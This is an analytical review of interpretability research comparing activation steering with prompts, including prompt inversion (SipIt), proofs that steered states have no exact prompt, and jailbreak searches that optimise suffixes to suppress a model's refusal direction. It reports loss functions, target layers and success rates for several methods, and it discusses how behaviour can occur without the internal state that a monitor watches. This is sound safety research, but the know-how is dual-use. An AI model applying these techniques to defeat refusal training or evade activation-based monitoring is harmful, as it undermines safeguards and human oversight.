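If every prompt has its own activations, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with the SipIt algorithm, which needs the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one produces the observed activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, this takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials instead of the $|\mathcal{V}|^T$ needed to try every prompt of that length.

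SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, which avoids most of the search. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. PEZ, which rounds a soft prompt at every step, took over 6,000 seconds and recovered nothing.

SipIt also tolerates some noise. Suppose that, after a given prefix, any two possible next tokens produce activations at least $\Delta$ apart. If the noise is smaller than $\Delta/2$, the observed activation is still closest to that of the correct token. This matters for steering because a slightly disturbed activation may still identify the prompt it came from, even if no prompt produces it exactly.

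SipIt solves an easier problem than GCG does because it receives a separate target for each position, so it can find the tokens one at a time. A search for a suffix usually has targets only at the last few positions, where the effects of all the tokens are mixed. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last activation alone determines the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

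### Why a steered activation almost never has a prompt

Imagine a model with two tokens, A and B, that accepts prompts of one or two tokens and has activations with only two entries. There are six prompts, so there are six reachable points in the plane. The coordinates here are invented:

| Prompt | A | B | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (−1, 2) | (1, 4) |

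Steering prompt A adds a vector $v$ to its activation. Only five of the infinitely many vectors in the plane lead from A to one of the other points, so a random vector will almost surely miss them, though it may land very close to one. With $v = (1.02, 2.99)$, the steered activation is (2.02, 2.99), which no prompt produces, but AB is only about 0.02 away. With $v = (-2, -2)$, it is (−1, −2), and the nearest reachable point is A itself, at a distance of 2.8.

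Real models have far more prompts and dimensions, but there are still gaps between the reachable points. Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems about this setting, assuming that steering adds the same vector at every token position, as is common in practice.

The first theorem covers random steering vectors. Leaving aside the vector's effect on earlier positions, the function to examine is

$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert h_\Theta(s') - (h_\Theta(s) + v) \rVert^2,$$

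which is zero when steering prompt $s$ gives exactly the activation of prompt $s'$. With $v = 0$, this is the function $f$ from the injectivity proof, which is not zero everywhere. So $g$ is not zero everywhere either, and the probability of an exact match is zero.

Difference-of-means vectors need a separate argument because they are not random. The same weights determine both the vector and the activations that it shifts, so in every model the shifted activation could conceivably be one that some prompt produces. This does happen when the vector comes from a single pair of prompts, $s$ and $s'$. The vector is then $h(s') - h(s)$, and adding it to $h(s)$ gives $h(s')$ exactly. In the toy model, the pair AB and A gives $v = (1, 3)$, and adding $v$ to the activation for A gives the activation for AB.

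The second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each contrasting set. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Under these conditions, Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which prompting does not reproduce the steered activation, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Chat templates violate the last assumption because every formatted prompt begins and ends with the same tokens. This is probably harmless, since in the simplest case of the proof, a final token shared by all the prompts cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

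The third theorem covers an adversary who chooses the vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's at one position. If the adversary keeps adding the same vector, the two activations will almost surely differ at the next position. An adversary who could pick a new vector for each position could match the other prompt's activations at every position, but that would no longer be ordinary steering.

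### Attempts to find a prompt anyway

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, three small chat models. They steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful requests, and towards an "evil" persona on ten questions about topics such as careers and privacy. They then searched for prompts that would produce the same activations as steering did.

SipIt recovered the prompts from the natural activations of all three models. On the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary came close to a match. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, word for word, and the model answered it as it normally would. Increasing the steering strength in the Llama model did not bring other tokens closer.

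A little algebra shows why this may happen. The steered activation $h + v$ is at distance $\lVert v \rVert$ from the original $h$. Another token's activation $h'$ is closer only if

$$v \cdot (h' - h) > \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2.$$

Swapping the token must therefore move the activation far along $v$ but not far in other directions. If $v$ represents something like refusal, changing one word will rarely do that. If $v$ is orthogonal to all the differences between tokens, the original token remains the nearest at any steering strength.

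The failure at the first token was also almost inevitable. An unsteered activation at that position depends on a single token, so a Llama model has only about 128,000 possible activations there. In a chat, a fixed template token comes before the user's text, so the user can't affect the first position. SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original. These results rule out a prompt that matches the steered activations position by position, but they don't show whether a longer prompt could produce a similar state just before the reply.

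#### Examples in the prompt

To allow longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They placed 1 to 64 examples before the test request, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant answer from the steered model. They then measured the distance between the natural activations with these examples and the steered activations without them, at the tokens of the request and of the steered answer.

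In the Llama model, the distance from the steered model's activations was smallest with no examples in the prompt and grew with the number of examples. At 32 and 64 examples the model refused much less often, so its behaviour had moved towards that of the steered model even though its activations had moved away. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly.

Total distance to the steered activation is a poor way to test Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that in-context examples and steering overcome refusal by different mechanisms, though the conclusion may be right. If steering moves an activation 5 units along the refusal direction, the unsteered activation is 5 units from the target. Now suppose the examples also move it 5 units along that direction, plus 8 units in perpendicular directions that reflect the prompt's new topic and length. The distance to the target grows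 from 5 to 8, even though the examples reproduced the whole effect on refusal. Measuring the projection onto the steering direction would show whether the examples reproduced that effect.

It is also unclear how similarly the prompted and steered models behaved. Mishra and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase. For one request about hacking, the model prompted with 64 examples described a social media campaign for network security. This was not a refusal, but it also differed from what the steered model wrote.

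#### Optimised prompts and copying

Three further attempts were preliminary:

- **Prefix tuning.** Mishra and colleagues trained between 1 and 15 soft tokens in front of a single request. The model did not reproduce the steered answer, and neither did it do so after they replaced the soft tokens with the nearest real ones. The theorems don't cover soft tokens, so nothing in the proof predicts the first of these failures.
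- **GEPA.** This method has a language model revise a prompt repeatedly in the light of its results. It tended to produce prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and asked for more of the same. In the example they give, the model still refused.
- **Copying.** They put the steered answer into the prompt and told the Llama model to repeat it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those words did not match the steered ones.

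### How close is close enough?

Exact equality is a strict standard. Adding a billionth to one entry of a natural activation almost surely makes it unreachable too, although the model will still write the same text. Unreachability in this sense therefore doesn't show that an activation is unusual, and it doesn't limit what a user can get the model to do. Mishra and colleagues write in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but their theorems are only about activations, and a model steered to answer in German behaves much like one asked to answer in German.

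Mishra and colleagues make a stronger case for their practical advice, which is not to treat a successful edit as proof that a prompt could do the same. They support it by comparing text and steering attacks. The advice doesn't really depend on the theorems, because even if every steered state had a matching prompt, nobody might be able to find it. For a search, the useful question is whether some prompt comes close enough to the steered state, which they leave to future work.

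A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that the activations of $10^{100}$ prompts, roughly the number of 20-token strings, filled a ball of radius $R$ evenly in $d$ dimensions. The one nearest to the centre would typically be at a distance of about

$$R \cdot 10^{-100/d}.$$

With $d = 2{,}000$, this is $0.89R$, so even the best of those prompts would be hardly any closer than an average one. With $d = 50$, it is $0.01R$. Real activations don't fill a ball evenly, so the exact figures mean little. But they suggest that a search is unlikely to match every entry of an arbitrary vector, and likely to match the few dozen quantities that matter for a behaviour, if there are so few. Winninger and colleagues' method, subspace rerouting, benefits from this because it only has to reach a region.

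Akar's German suffixes directly test approximate matching, since they worked on most questions without exactly reproducing the steered activations. His target was easier to match than the one Mishra and colleagues used because it covered only the template tokens.

He also tried a target that covered the question. A suffix can't affect the tokens before it, so he optimised a prefix instead. At his usual steering strength, Gemma-2-2B answered 60% of 30 questions in German when the prefix had to match the target only at the template tokens, and 33% when it also had to match at the question's tokens. This drop suggests that some of the gap between his results and those of Mishra and colleagues comes from how many positions each tried to match.

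Soft suffixes give a rough idea of how much the restriction to real tokens lowers the success rate. With the steering vector at half its usual strength, discrete suffixes produced German answers to 53% of the questions on Gemma-2-2B and 80% on Qwen3-1.7B. Twenty soft tokens trained on the same target produced them for 97% and 93%. Some of the difference may be due to the optimiser, because gradient descent on continuous vectors is less likely to get stuck than a search over token swaps. When Akar replaced the soft tokens with their nearest real ones, none of the answers were in German.

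His result also indicates that soft tokens can reproduce the effect of a steering vector in some settings. Mishra and colleagues' prefix tuning may therefore have failed more because of where they placed the soft tokens or how they trained them than because of any limit on what soft tokens can do.

### From prompts to edits

Conversely, any prompt's effect can be written as an edit to the activations, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out. The edit is found by running the model on the same reply with and without an added instruction, then subtracting the activations without it from those with it. Adding this difference at each position of the run without the instruction reproduces the instruction's effect exactly. Prompts are in this sense a special case of editing, but the edit usually needs a different vector for every token, whereas ordinary steering uses one vector throughout.

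In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask when a single vector is sufficient. They consider one attention head, which outputs a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. Suppose the head gives the last token of a request a raw weight of 3 and an added instruction token a raw weight of 1, with values $v_t$ and $v_p$. Together they contribute $3v_t + v_p$ to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. Removing the instruction token would leave the head's output unchanged if the last token instead had the value $\frac{1}{4}(3v_t + v_p)$ and a raw weight of 4.

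A single edit to the last token's activation can produce both the right value and the right attention weight. Moving the activation part of the way towards that of the instruction token corrects the value. Also moving it in a direction that the head ignores when it computes values corrects the weight. An exact match is possible whenever at least one such direction affects the weight.

The match holds for one token that reads from the context. Other tokens may weight the instruction and the rest of the context differently, and the error can then grow in proportion to the distance between their activations and a set for which the edit still works. Longer instructions tend to shrink that set. In Zhu and Zhu's measurements on real attention heads, the match likewise became less accurate with more instruction tokens. Zhu and Zhu hold the rest of the context fixed and don't claim that the match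 extends to a whole model, so their result is compatible with the theorems of Mishra and colleagues.

Their behavioural experiments may be more useful for designing a search. Across four models and five tasks, steering only a short span starting at the last prompt token, or sometimes only that token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. If editing one position is enough, a prompt may only need to approximate the steered activation at that position, which is much easier than matching a whole sequence.

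Akar also made steering vectors from his suffixes. For each of 30 questions, he subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, then averaged the differences. When he steered Gemma-2-2B with this average at twice its original size, it answered 80% of the questions in German, compared with 63% when he used the vector from each question's own suffix. Averaging probably removed much of what was particular to one suffix or question. So although the suffixes did not reproduce the steered activations, they seem to have shifted the model's activations in a common direction that was enough by itself to produce German.

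### Steering and examples as changes of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, defend a view that seems opposed to that of Mishra and colleagues. They treat a model's behaviour as if it depended on how strongly the model believes that some concept applies, such as a particular persona. For a concept $c$, its absence $c'$ and a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

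$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior, the model's belief before any evidence, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. On this account, steering changes the prior in proportion to the steering strength, and examples add evidence, with each new example adding less than the one before. Since the two terms are added, a certain amount of steering should have the same effect on behaviour as a certain number of examples.

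The account also explains why behaviour can change suddenly. If the log odds of a behaviour start at −4, its probability is about 2%. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probability to 12%, and examples that add another 2 raise it to 50%. Adding 2 more raises it to 88%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 example answers in character, steered it at various strengths, and asked whether it would make a given statement. They fitted their formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

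This is strong evidence that the two methods combine in a simple way, at least for yes-or-no answers about personas. It also suggests that, for these behaviours, a user who can only type prompts could make up for the lack of a steering vector by adding examples. It is not evidence that the two methods produce the same activations, because the formula predicts a single probability, which many different activations can produce.

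Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but object that the two methods are not equivalent inside the model. Both claims can be true. The conflict is over Bigelow and colleagues' further assumption that examples and steering both turn the model's internal representation towards the same concept vector. If they do, the projection onto that vector should rise with the number of examples, whatever happens to the rest of the activation. Mishra and colleagues found that the total distance grows, which is compatible with either a rising or a falling projection.

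## When a prompt reaches the target state, does the intended behaviour follow?

The original GCG search selects suffixes only by how likely they make a chosen output, but such suffixes can also move a model's activations along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues observed this in 2024 with one adversarial suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last token had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction both without a suffix and with a random one. The adversarial suffix lowered the similarity to about the level of harmless instructions.

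They also examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend mostly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, their attention shifted to the suffix, and they contributed much less to the refusal direction.

One suffix in one model can't show that this happens generally. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, though the model may represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. But if such suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, one could search for a suffix that suppresses it and check the output only afterwards. Winninger and colleagues did this in March 2025 with a method they call subspace rerouting.

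### Three targets and their losses

Subspace rerouting uses a GCG-style search, but its loss doesn't include a desired reply. Winninger and colleagues tried it with three kinds of target on four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

For the probe target, they used their linear probes, which classify the last token's activation as harmful or harmless. The printed loss is

$$-\sum_k \alpha_k \log(1 - p_k),$$

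where $p_k$ is the output of the probe at the $k$-th chosen layer and $\alpha_k$ is that layer's weight. The paper defines $p_k$ as the probability of "harmless", but the formula only works if it is the probability of "harmful". Minimising the loss pushes $p_k$ towards zero. When $p_k$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, the loss at that layer falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Under the printed definition, the search would therefore move activations further into the harmful region. The definition is probably a slip, because the probes' weights resembled the refusal direction and their output should therefore be high for harmful requests.

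The direction target sets a value for the projection onto the refusal direction. If $e_k^*$ is the activation that the original request produces at the $k$-th chosen layer, and $e_k$ is the one it produces with the suffix, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \big((1 + a_k)\langle \hat{r}_k, e_k^* \rangle - \langle \hat{r}_k, e_k \rangle\big)^2.$$

The coefficient $a_k$ sets how far the projection should move. If the original projection is 4 and the coefficient is −3, the target is $(1 - 3) \times 4 = -8$. A coefficient of −1 would give a target of zero, which corresponds to removing the direction, and −2 would give −4. With the target at −8, a suffix that brings the projection to either −6 or −10 has a squared error of 4, because this loss also penalises overshooting. The probe loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the activation moves further into the harmless region.

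The attention target is based on the heads that behave differently for successful and failed suffixes. Winninger and colleagues define a head's hijack score as the share of its attention, at the last token, that goes to the suffix. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the request, 20% on the suffix and 10% on the template, its score is 0.2. One loss rewards higher scores in the chosen heads.

A second attention loss tries to make the chosen heads' outputs as small as possible. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so the search can't set them all to zero and has to find tokens that make the weighted average of the value vectors small. This loss worked slightly better but needed more steps, and Winninger and colleagues used it for their main results. The results for the "attention" target therefore come from suppressing the heads' outputs, which doesn't require any particular attention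 pattern.

They chose the heads using activation patching. They ran the model on harmless requests, replaced one head's output with its output on a harmful request, and measured how far this moved the model's predictions towards refusal. They had to target a group of three or four heads, rather than only the most influential one, to reach reasonable success rates.

### A change at one layer can disappear in later ones

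Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model from Meta, has 16 layers. Winninger and colleagues tested which of them a search has to target, using the probe loss and a suffix of only three tokens.

When the search targeted only layer 5, it moved the activation into the harmless region at that layer, but the probes at the following layers soon classified it as harmful again, and the model refused in every attempt. Targeting layers 5 and 14 succeeded in 54% of attempts. In the successful attempts, the probes between those layers gave a probability of "harmless" of around 0.6, which rose near the end. In the failed attempts, the activation returned fully to the harmful region in the middle layers. When the search targeted layers 5, 10 and 14, every attempt succeeded, and the probability of "harmless" stayed close to 1 from layer 5 onwards.

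The reversal probably happens partly because a suffix can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. Even if the last token's activation looks harmless at layer 5, attention heads in later layers can still attend to the request and add information about it back to the last position. This would fit Arditi and colleagues' finding that the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction.

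Winninger and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the model's representation of refusal develops across layers. They computed a refusal direction for each layer and found that these directions become nearly identical about two-thirds of the way through all four models. Probes trained on one late layer also classified activations from other late layers accurately. An activation in the harmless region at layer 10 therefore has a good chance of being there at layer 14, while the boundary at layer 5 is less closely related to the later ones.

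Their analysis of which layers affect the output also gives a reason to target layer 14. They measured how much each part of the model directly pushes the output towards "I", which begins Llama's refusals, rather than "Here", which begins its compliant replies. The largest contributions came from the MLP in layer 13 and the attention heads in layer 14.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the number of targeted layers and their position, because it includes no run with layer 14 alone or with layers 10 and 14. Winninger and colleagues say they did not have time to compare enough combinations. They suggest that early targets help mainly as intermediate steps, because the search reaches them fastest and can then start on later layers from a better position. But the failures at layer 5 show that a search can reach its target state without changing the behaviour, if later layers can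 undo the change.

### Matching a projection or matching the whole state

Winninger and colleagues report that their suffixes had effects similar to those of direct steering. This is consistent with the theorems of Mishra and colleagues, which concern exact matches of the whole vector. Subspace rerouting only has to match one number at the last token in each targeted layer, the projection onto the refusal direction.

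Suppose an activation had just two entries, and the first was its projection onto the refusal direction. A harmful request produces (4, 3). Direct steering with a coefficient of −3 changes this to (−8, 3), while the best suffix produces (−7, 9). The suffix misses the target projection by only 1, but its activation is about 6.1 away from the steered one. In a real model, thousands of other entries can differ in the same way. The loss term for the rest of the activation had little effect, so the search was barely constrained outside the projection.

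Even the projection doesn't have to match exactly, because the acceptance region is the half of the activation space where the projection is below zero. Many prompts can have a negative projection, even if none has a projection of exactly −8.

To compare the suffixes with steering, Winninger and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on 60 harmful sentences in four ways: unchanged, with random tokens added, with successful suffixes from the direction search added, and with the activations edited directly. The search and the edits both targeted layers 5, 8, 10 and 14, but the search needed a coefficient of −3 to have an effect similar to direct editing with −2.

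The suffixes kept the cosine similarity to each layer's refusal direction negative through the rest of the model, including at layers the search had not targeted. After a direct edit, the similarity rose above zero before the next edit pushed it down again. Winninger and colleagues suggest that the edits produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and that later layers correct them.

At least part of this difference may have a simpler explanation. An edit acts only at the chosen layers, while a suffix stays in the prompt, where every layer can attend to it. The comparison also included only successful suffixes. Suffixes whose effect disappeared in the later layers would probably have failed and been left out, making the effect look more stable than it is across all attempts.

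Winninger and colleagues then compared the activations more broadly using principal component analysis, which displays high-dimensional data along the few directions in which it varies most. In the middle layers, the activations formed four separate groups: those for unchanged sentences, those for sentences with random tokens, those for sentences with successful suffixes, and those edited directly. In the deeper layers, the first three groups came together, while the edited activations stayed apart. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, gave a similar result. Activations with successful suffixes were closer to those for unchanged sentences than the edited activations were, especially in later layers.

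By this measure, a successful suffix had about the same effect as a random one. This supports the claim that a suffix disturbs the model's activations less than an edit does. But only successful suffixes reliably stop the model from refusing, so the measure hardly detects the change that matters. A small overall difference in activations can therefore accompany a large difference in behaviour.

Winninger and colleagues propose using the search to test steering vectors. If the search quickly finds a prompt with the same effect as a vector, the model may be able to produce the steered behaviour naturally. A loss that stays high may mean that it can't, but this inference is weaker because the search can also stop at a local minimum when a good prompt exists.

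### How often the models complied

In their main test, Winninger and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and placed the optimised tokens after each one. The probe and direction searches targeted two to five layers, depending on the model, and the attention search targeted four heads. They compared these searches with nanoGCG, a public implementation of GCG with several later improvements. The table gives the attack success rates.

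| Model | Probe | Direction | Attention | nanoGCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

The figures for attention are the least reliable. For the two Llama models and Gemma, they cover several attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Winninger and colleagues say the 94% for Qwen can be disregarded, because targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well. They suspect almost any added text may jailbreak this model.

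In a separate test, nanoGCG succeeded on Gemma in 20% of single attempts and reached the main table's figure of 53% only when it had ten attempts. The 0% for the larger Llama model comes from only 24 attempts in that test. The probe search still succeeded far more often on both Llama models, where nanoGCG almost always failed.

It's unclear why the direction target did so much worse than the probe target on three of the models, since the two define nearly the same boundary. Winninger and colleagues suspect their choice of loss is the cause. One possible problem is that the target value depends on the original projection. If the original projection is only 0.5, a coefficient of −3 gives a target of −1, which is just inside the acceptance region, and moving further inside would not improve the loss.

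The probe search took between about 6 seconds and 4 minutes to find a jailbreak, after roughly 15 minutes to train the probes for a model. The paper lists times of 2,181 to 5,610 minutes for nanoGCG on the three models where it succeeded, but these figures are probably in seconds. That would make them 36 to 94 minutes, close to the times per attempt that the paper gives elsewhere. Even if they are in seconds, the probe search was more than ten times as fast on each of these models.

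The suffixes transferred poorly between models. Winninger and colleagues tried each model's suffixes on the other three, and in half of the 12 combinations none worked. The highest success rate was 33%, for suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B tried on Qwen. Qwen complied with 12% of requests without any suffix, so its rates of 13% with suffixes from the larger Llama and 6% with those from Gemma are not evidence of transfer.

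To decide whether an attempt had succeeded, Winninger and colleagues first removed replies with explicit refusal phrases. They then gave a language model some scored examples and had it rate whether the remaining replies were genuinely harmful, and they checked ambiguous cases by hand. They didn't trust phrase matching alone because one reply from Gemma opened by agreeing and then declined. They also rejected a harmful-content classifier because it had flagged a script that contained only placeholders and missed a reply they considered a real jailbreak.

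Within a single search, the suffix with the lowest loss was not the best one. In a 16-second run on one request, 92 of 160 candidates got Llama 3.2 1B to comply. The candidate with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed, while many with losses around 0.11 succeeded. Keeping several candidates and testing each one's output therefore makes sense. The success rate for a request can also depend on how many candidates the attacker tests.

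### Compliance without harmful content

A model can appear to comply with a request without providing anything harmful. Winninger and colleagues found that many suffixes for requests about explosives led the model to write Python classes with names like "Explosion". When the added text was long or came before the request, the model often answered a different question. Llama answered nearly all requests about explosives with cake recipes.

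These replies are a reasonable result of the chosen target. A training pair for the probes might contrast attacking a database with protecting it, so a suffix can move the activation to the harmless side by changing what the whole prompt appears to ask for. If the model then answers the harmless question, the search has reached its target and the model has behaved properly. The Python classes probably also reflect the data, since 46% of AdvBench's requests concern cybersecurity.

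Some of the suffixes were readable enough to suggest how this happens. About 30% of the five-token suffixes found for Llama 3.2 1B with the direction target formed a nearly coherent phrase. Words such as "responsibly", "ethical" and "simulation" appeared repeatedly. Winninger and colleagues also searched for words that would raise rather than lower the projection when they completed an unfinished sentence, and found slurs, insults and words associated with crime. So the projection seems to respond strongly to individual words, and a few reassuring ones may lower it while altering the original request.

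The refusal direction may also be closely tied to how refusals begin. Winninger and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as the model's final activation and reads off the most likely next token. For the refusal directions of layers 13 to 15 in Llama 3.2 1B, this token was "I", the usual first word of the model's refusals. Suppressing such a direction could change the opening of a reply more reliably than its content.

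Akar measured how much these two effects differ. He scored each reply once for the absence of refusal phrases and once with the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to judge whether a reply carries out a harmful request. The table shows his results for Gemma-2-2B on 22 harmful requests, each from a different category.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Direct steering at the template tokens | 81.8% | 50.0% |
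| Direction target at the last token | 100% | 4.5% |
| Direction target at all template tokens | 100% | 22.7% |
| Full steered activation at the template tokens | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| GCG with a target sentence | 36.4% | 13.6% |

With the direction search at the last token, the model used no refusal phrases in any of its 22 replies, but only one reply (4.5%) was judged harmful. Without any suffix, between 4.5% and 13.6% of replies were judged harmful across the four models tested. Matching the full activation produced six harmful replies and the direction search at the same tokens produced five, so these results don't show that either target is better.

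Akar's direction search used the angle-based loss from Winninger and colleagues' code, which he had also tried for German. They had reported a rate of 54% for their direction target on the same model. When Akar applied the HarmBench classifier to outputs from their paper, he also got substantially lower rates than they reported, and he attributes the difference to the judge. But he did not rerun the probe search, which had given their best results on three of the four models. His experiment therefore raises doubts about the size of the published rates, but it doesn't show what rate the probe search would get under a stricter judge.

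His results also suggest two reasons why the behaviour may not follow. Direct steering produced harmful replies to only half of the requests, so even a prompt that perfectly reproduced the steered state should fail on the others. Suffixes that approximated this state succeeded on about a quarter of requests, which suggests that the imperfect match explains the failures on roughly another quarter. Some of these failures came from stopping the search early, since running it for 500 steps instead of 250 raised the success rate from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B.

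Direct steering had been much more reliable for German than for refusal. The suffixes also worked far better for German, although Akar saw no strong difference between the loss curves for the two concepts. His method's advantage over an ordinary target sentence didn't carry over to refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, GCG with a target sentence produced harmful replies to 50% of the requests, compared with 40.9% for his method at the same number of steps. How well the behaviour follows seems to depend heavily on the concept and on whether the chosen vector controls the behaviour, as the probe's direction apparently did in Graham and colleagues' backdoor experiment.

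Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found an even larger gap between avoiding refusal phrases and giving harmful answers. They optimised suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat with five losses based on its refusal direction at layer 14. One loss pushed the projection onto that direction below zero at a single layer and position. The other four pushed it towards zero, at the same layer and position or across more layers, more positions or both. For each loss, they trained one suffix for 200 steps and tested it on new requests.

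With the suffixes, 76% to 91% of replies contained no refusal phrases, but the HarmBench classifier judged only 0% to 4% of replies harmful. Without a suffix, 39% of replies already lacked the listed phrases and none were harmful, so phrase matching alone gives a very misleading success rate for this model. Removing the refusal direction from the activations produced harmful replies to 62% of requests. The direction therefore influences whether the model gives harmful answers, but the suffixes did not have the same effect as removing it.

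Cakar and colleagues found that suppressing refusal across all layers and positions gave the highest rate of replies without refusal phrases, 91%, but only 1% were judged harmful, compared with 4% for the loss at a single layer and position. They conclude that the loss over all layers and positions works better than targeting one place, but it also includes terms for the request's own tokens, which the suffix can't affect. It's unclear from the success rates whether the suffixes failed to lower the projection enough or lowered it without producing harmful answers.

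*Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026) reports much higher success rates for STEER, a method that rewords a request to lower its projection onto the refusal direction. On six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, STEER succeeded on up to 93% of requests in JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, and up to 96.7% in AdvBench. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attempt as a success only if the model had not refused and the answer was harmful. STEER could revise each request up to eight times and stopped when the same judge reported a success, so any reply it wrongly judged harmful would also raise the rate.

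In Llama-3-8B, the average projection was +3.6 for 167 refusals and −1.2 for 164 other replies. Cahyono concludes that the projection determines whether the model refuses. But the two groups overlap somewhat, and the requests differ in wording as well as in projection, so this comparison alone can't establish that the projection causes refusal. The comparison also separates replies only by whether the model refused, so a low projection is evidence that the model will answer, but not that the answer will be harmful.

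## Can the behaviour occur without the target state, or the state without the behaviour?

An internal state is sufficient for a behaviour if the model shows the behaviour whenever it is in that state, and necessary if the model shows the behaviour only in that state. Searching for a prompt that reaches a target state relies on the state being sufficient. Someone who monitors activations for signs of misbehaviour relies on it being necessary, because they will miss any misbehaviour that occurs without the state.

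A readout, such as a probe's output or a projection onto a direction, can predict a behaviour well even when the state it detects is neither necessary nor sufficient for that behaviour. Suppose a probe flags 50 of 100 prompts, and the model misbehaves on 40 of those and on 10 of the rest. The probe predicts the behaviour correctly on 80 prompts, but on 10 the state occurs without the behaviour, and on another 10 the behaviour occurs without the state. Such exceptions may not matter much on ordinary prompts. But a search keeps the inputs that score best on its objective, so if the objective covers only the readout or only the behaviour, the search can select inputs that produce one without the other.

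In some of the experiments described earlier, the state and the behaviour did not occur together. Winninger and colleagues' suffixes moved Llama's activation to the harmless side at layer 5 without ending the refusals. The examples that Mishra and colleagues put in a prompt made a model refuse less, though its activations moved away from the steered ones. Africa and Holmes's invented token allows a more direct test, because they trained the model to tie a behaviour to one specific state.

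### A trait tied to an invented token

Africa and Holmes trained the token before they trained the model. They took about 1,000 requests, each with one answer that showed the unwanted trait and one that did not, and turned them into questions. Some asked whether an answer contained the quality that the token stood for, and others asked which of two answers contained more of it. The model's own weights stayed frozen, and only the token's two vectors could change: $e_z$, which represents the token in the input, and $u_z$, which the model uses to predict it. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, the loss was

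$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a \mid q)\big] + 0.1 \sum_{v \in \{e_z,\, u_z\}} \max(0, \lVert v \rVert_2 - m)^2,$$

where $m$ is the median length of the vocabulary's embeddings. The second term discourages vectors much longer than ordinary ones.

They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples. In half of them, the token was the entire system prompt and the answer showed the trait, for example by giving reckless advice about extreme sports. The other half paired different system prompts with safe answers. Deleting the token's vectors afterwards blocked access to the trait but did not remove it, since it came back when they restored the vectors.

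To find out whether typed text could produce the same state as the token, they recorded the residual stream at the last prompt position, averaged over the middle third of the layers and over eight requests. They did this for the token and for about 1,040 typed system prompts, most of them single random tokens. If $h_z$ is the token's state and $h_s$ the state for a typed prompt $s$, the isolation of the token is

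$$\frac{\min_s \lVert h_z - h_s \rVert}{\text{median}_s \, \min_{s' \neq s} \lVert h_s - h_{s'} \rVert}.$$

An isolation of 5 means the nearest typed state is five times as far away as typed states usually are from their nearest neighbours. A second measure, the extent, is the furthest that any typed prompt gets in the direction the token moves the activation, divided by the distance the token covers. This direction leaves out the two directions in which typed states vary most.

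In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any point looks separate from the others, so Africa and Holmes repeated both measurements with each typed prompt in place of the token. The table shows the results for the sports task, with the most extreme 5% of typed prompts for comparison.

| Model | Isolation of the token | 95th percentile for typed prompts | Extent for the token | 5th percentile for typed prompts |
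|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.9 | 1.7 | 31% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.7 | 1.9 | 77% | 92% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 22.4 | 2.1 | 47% | 111% |

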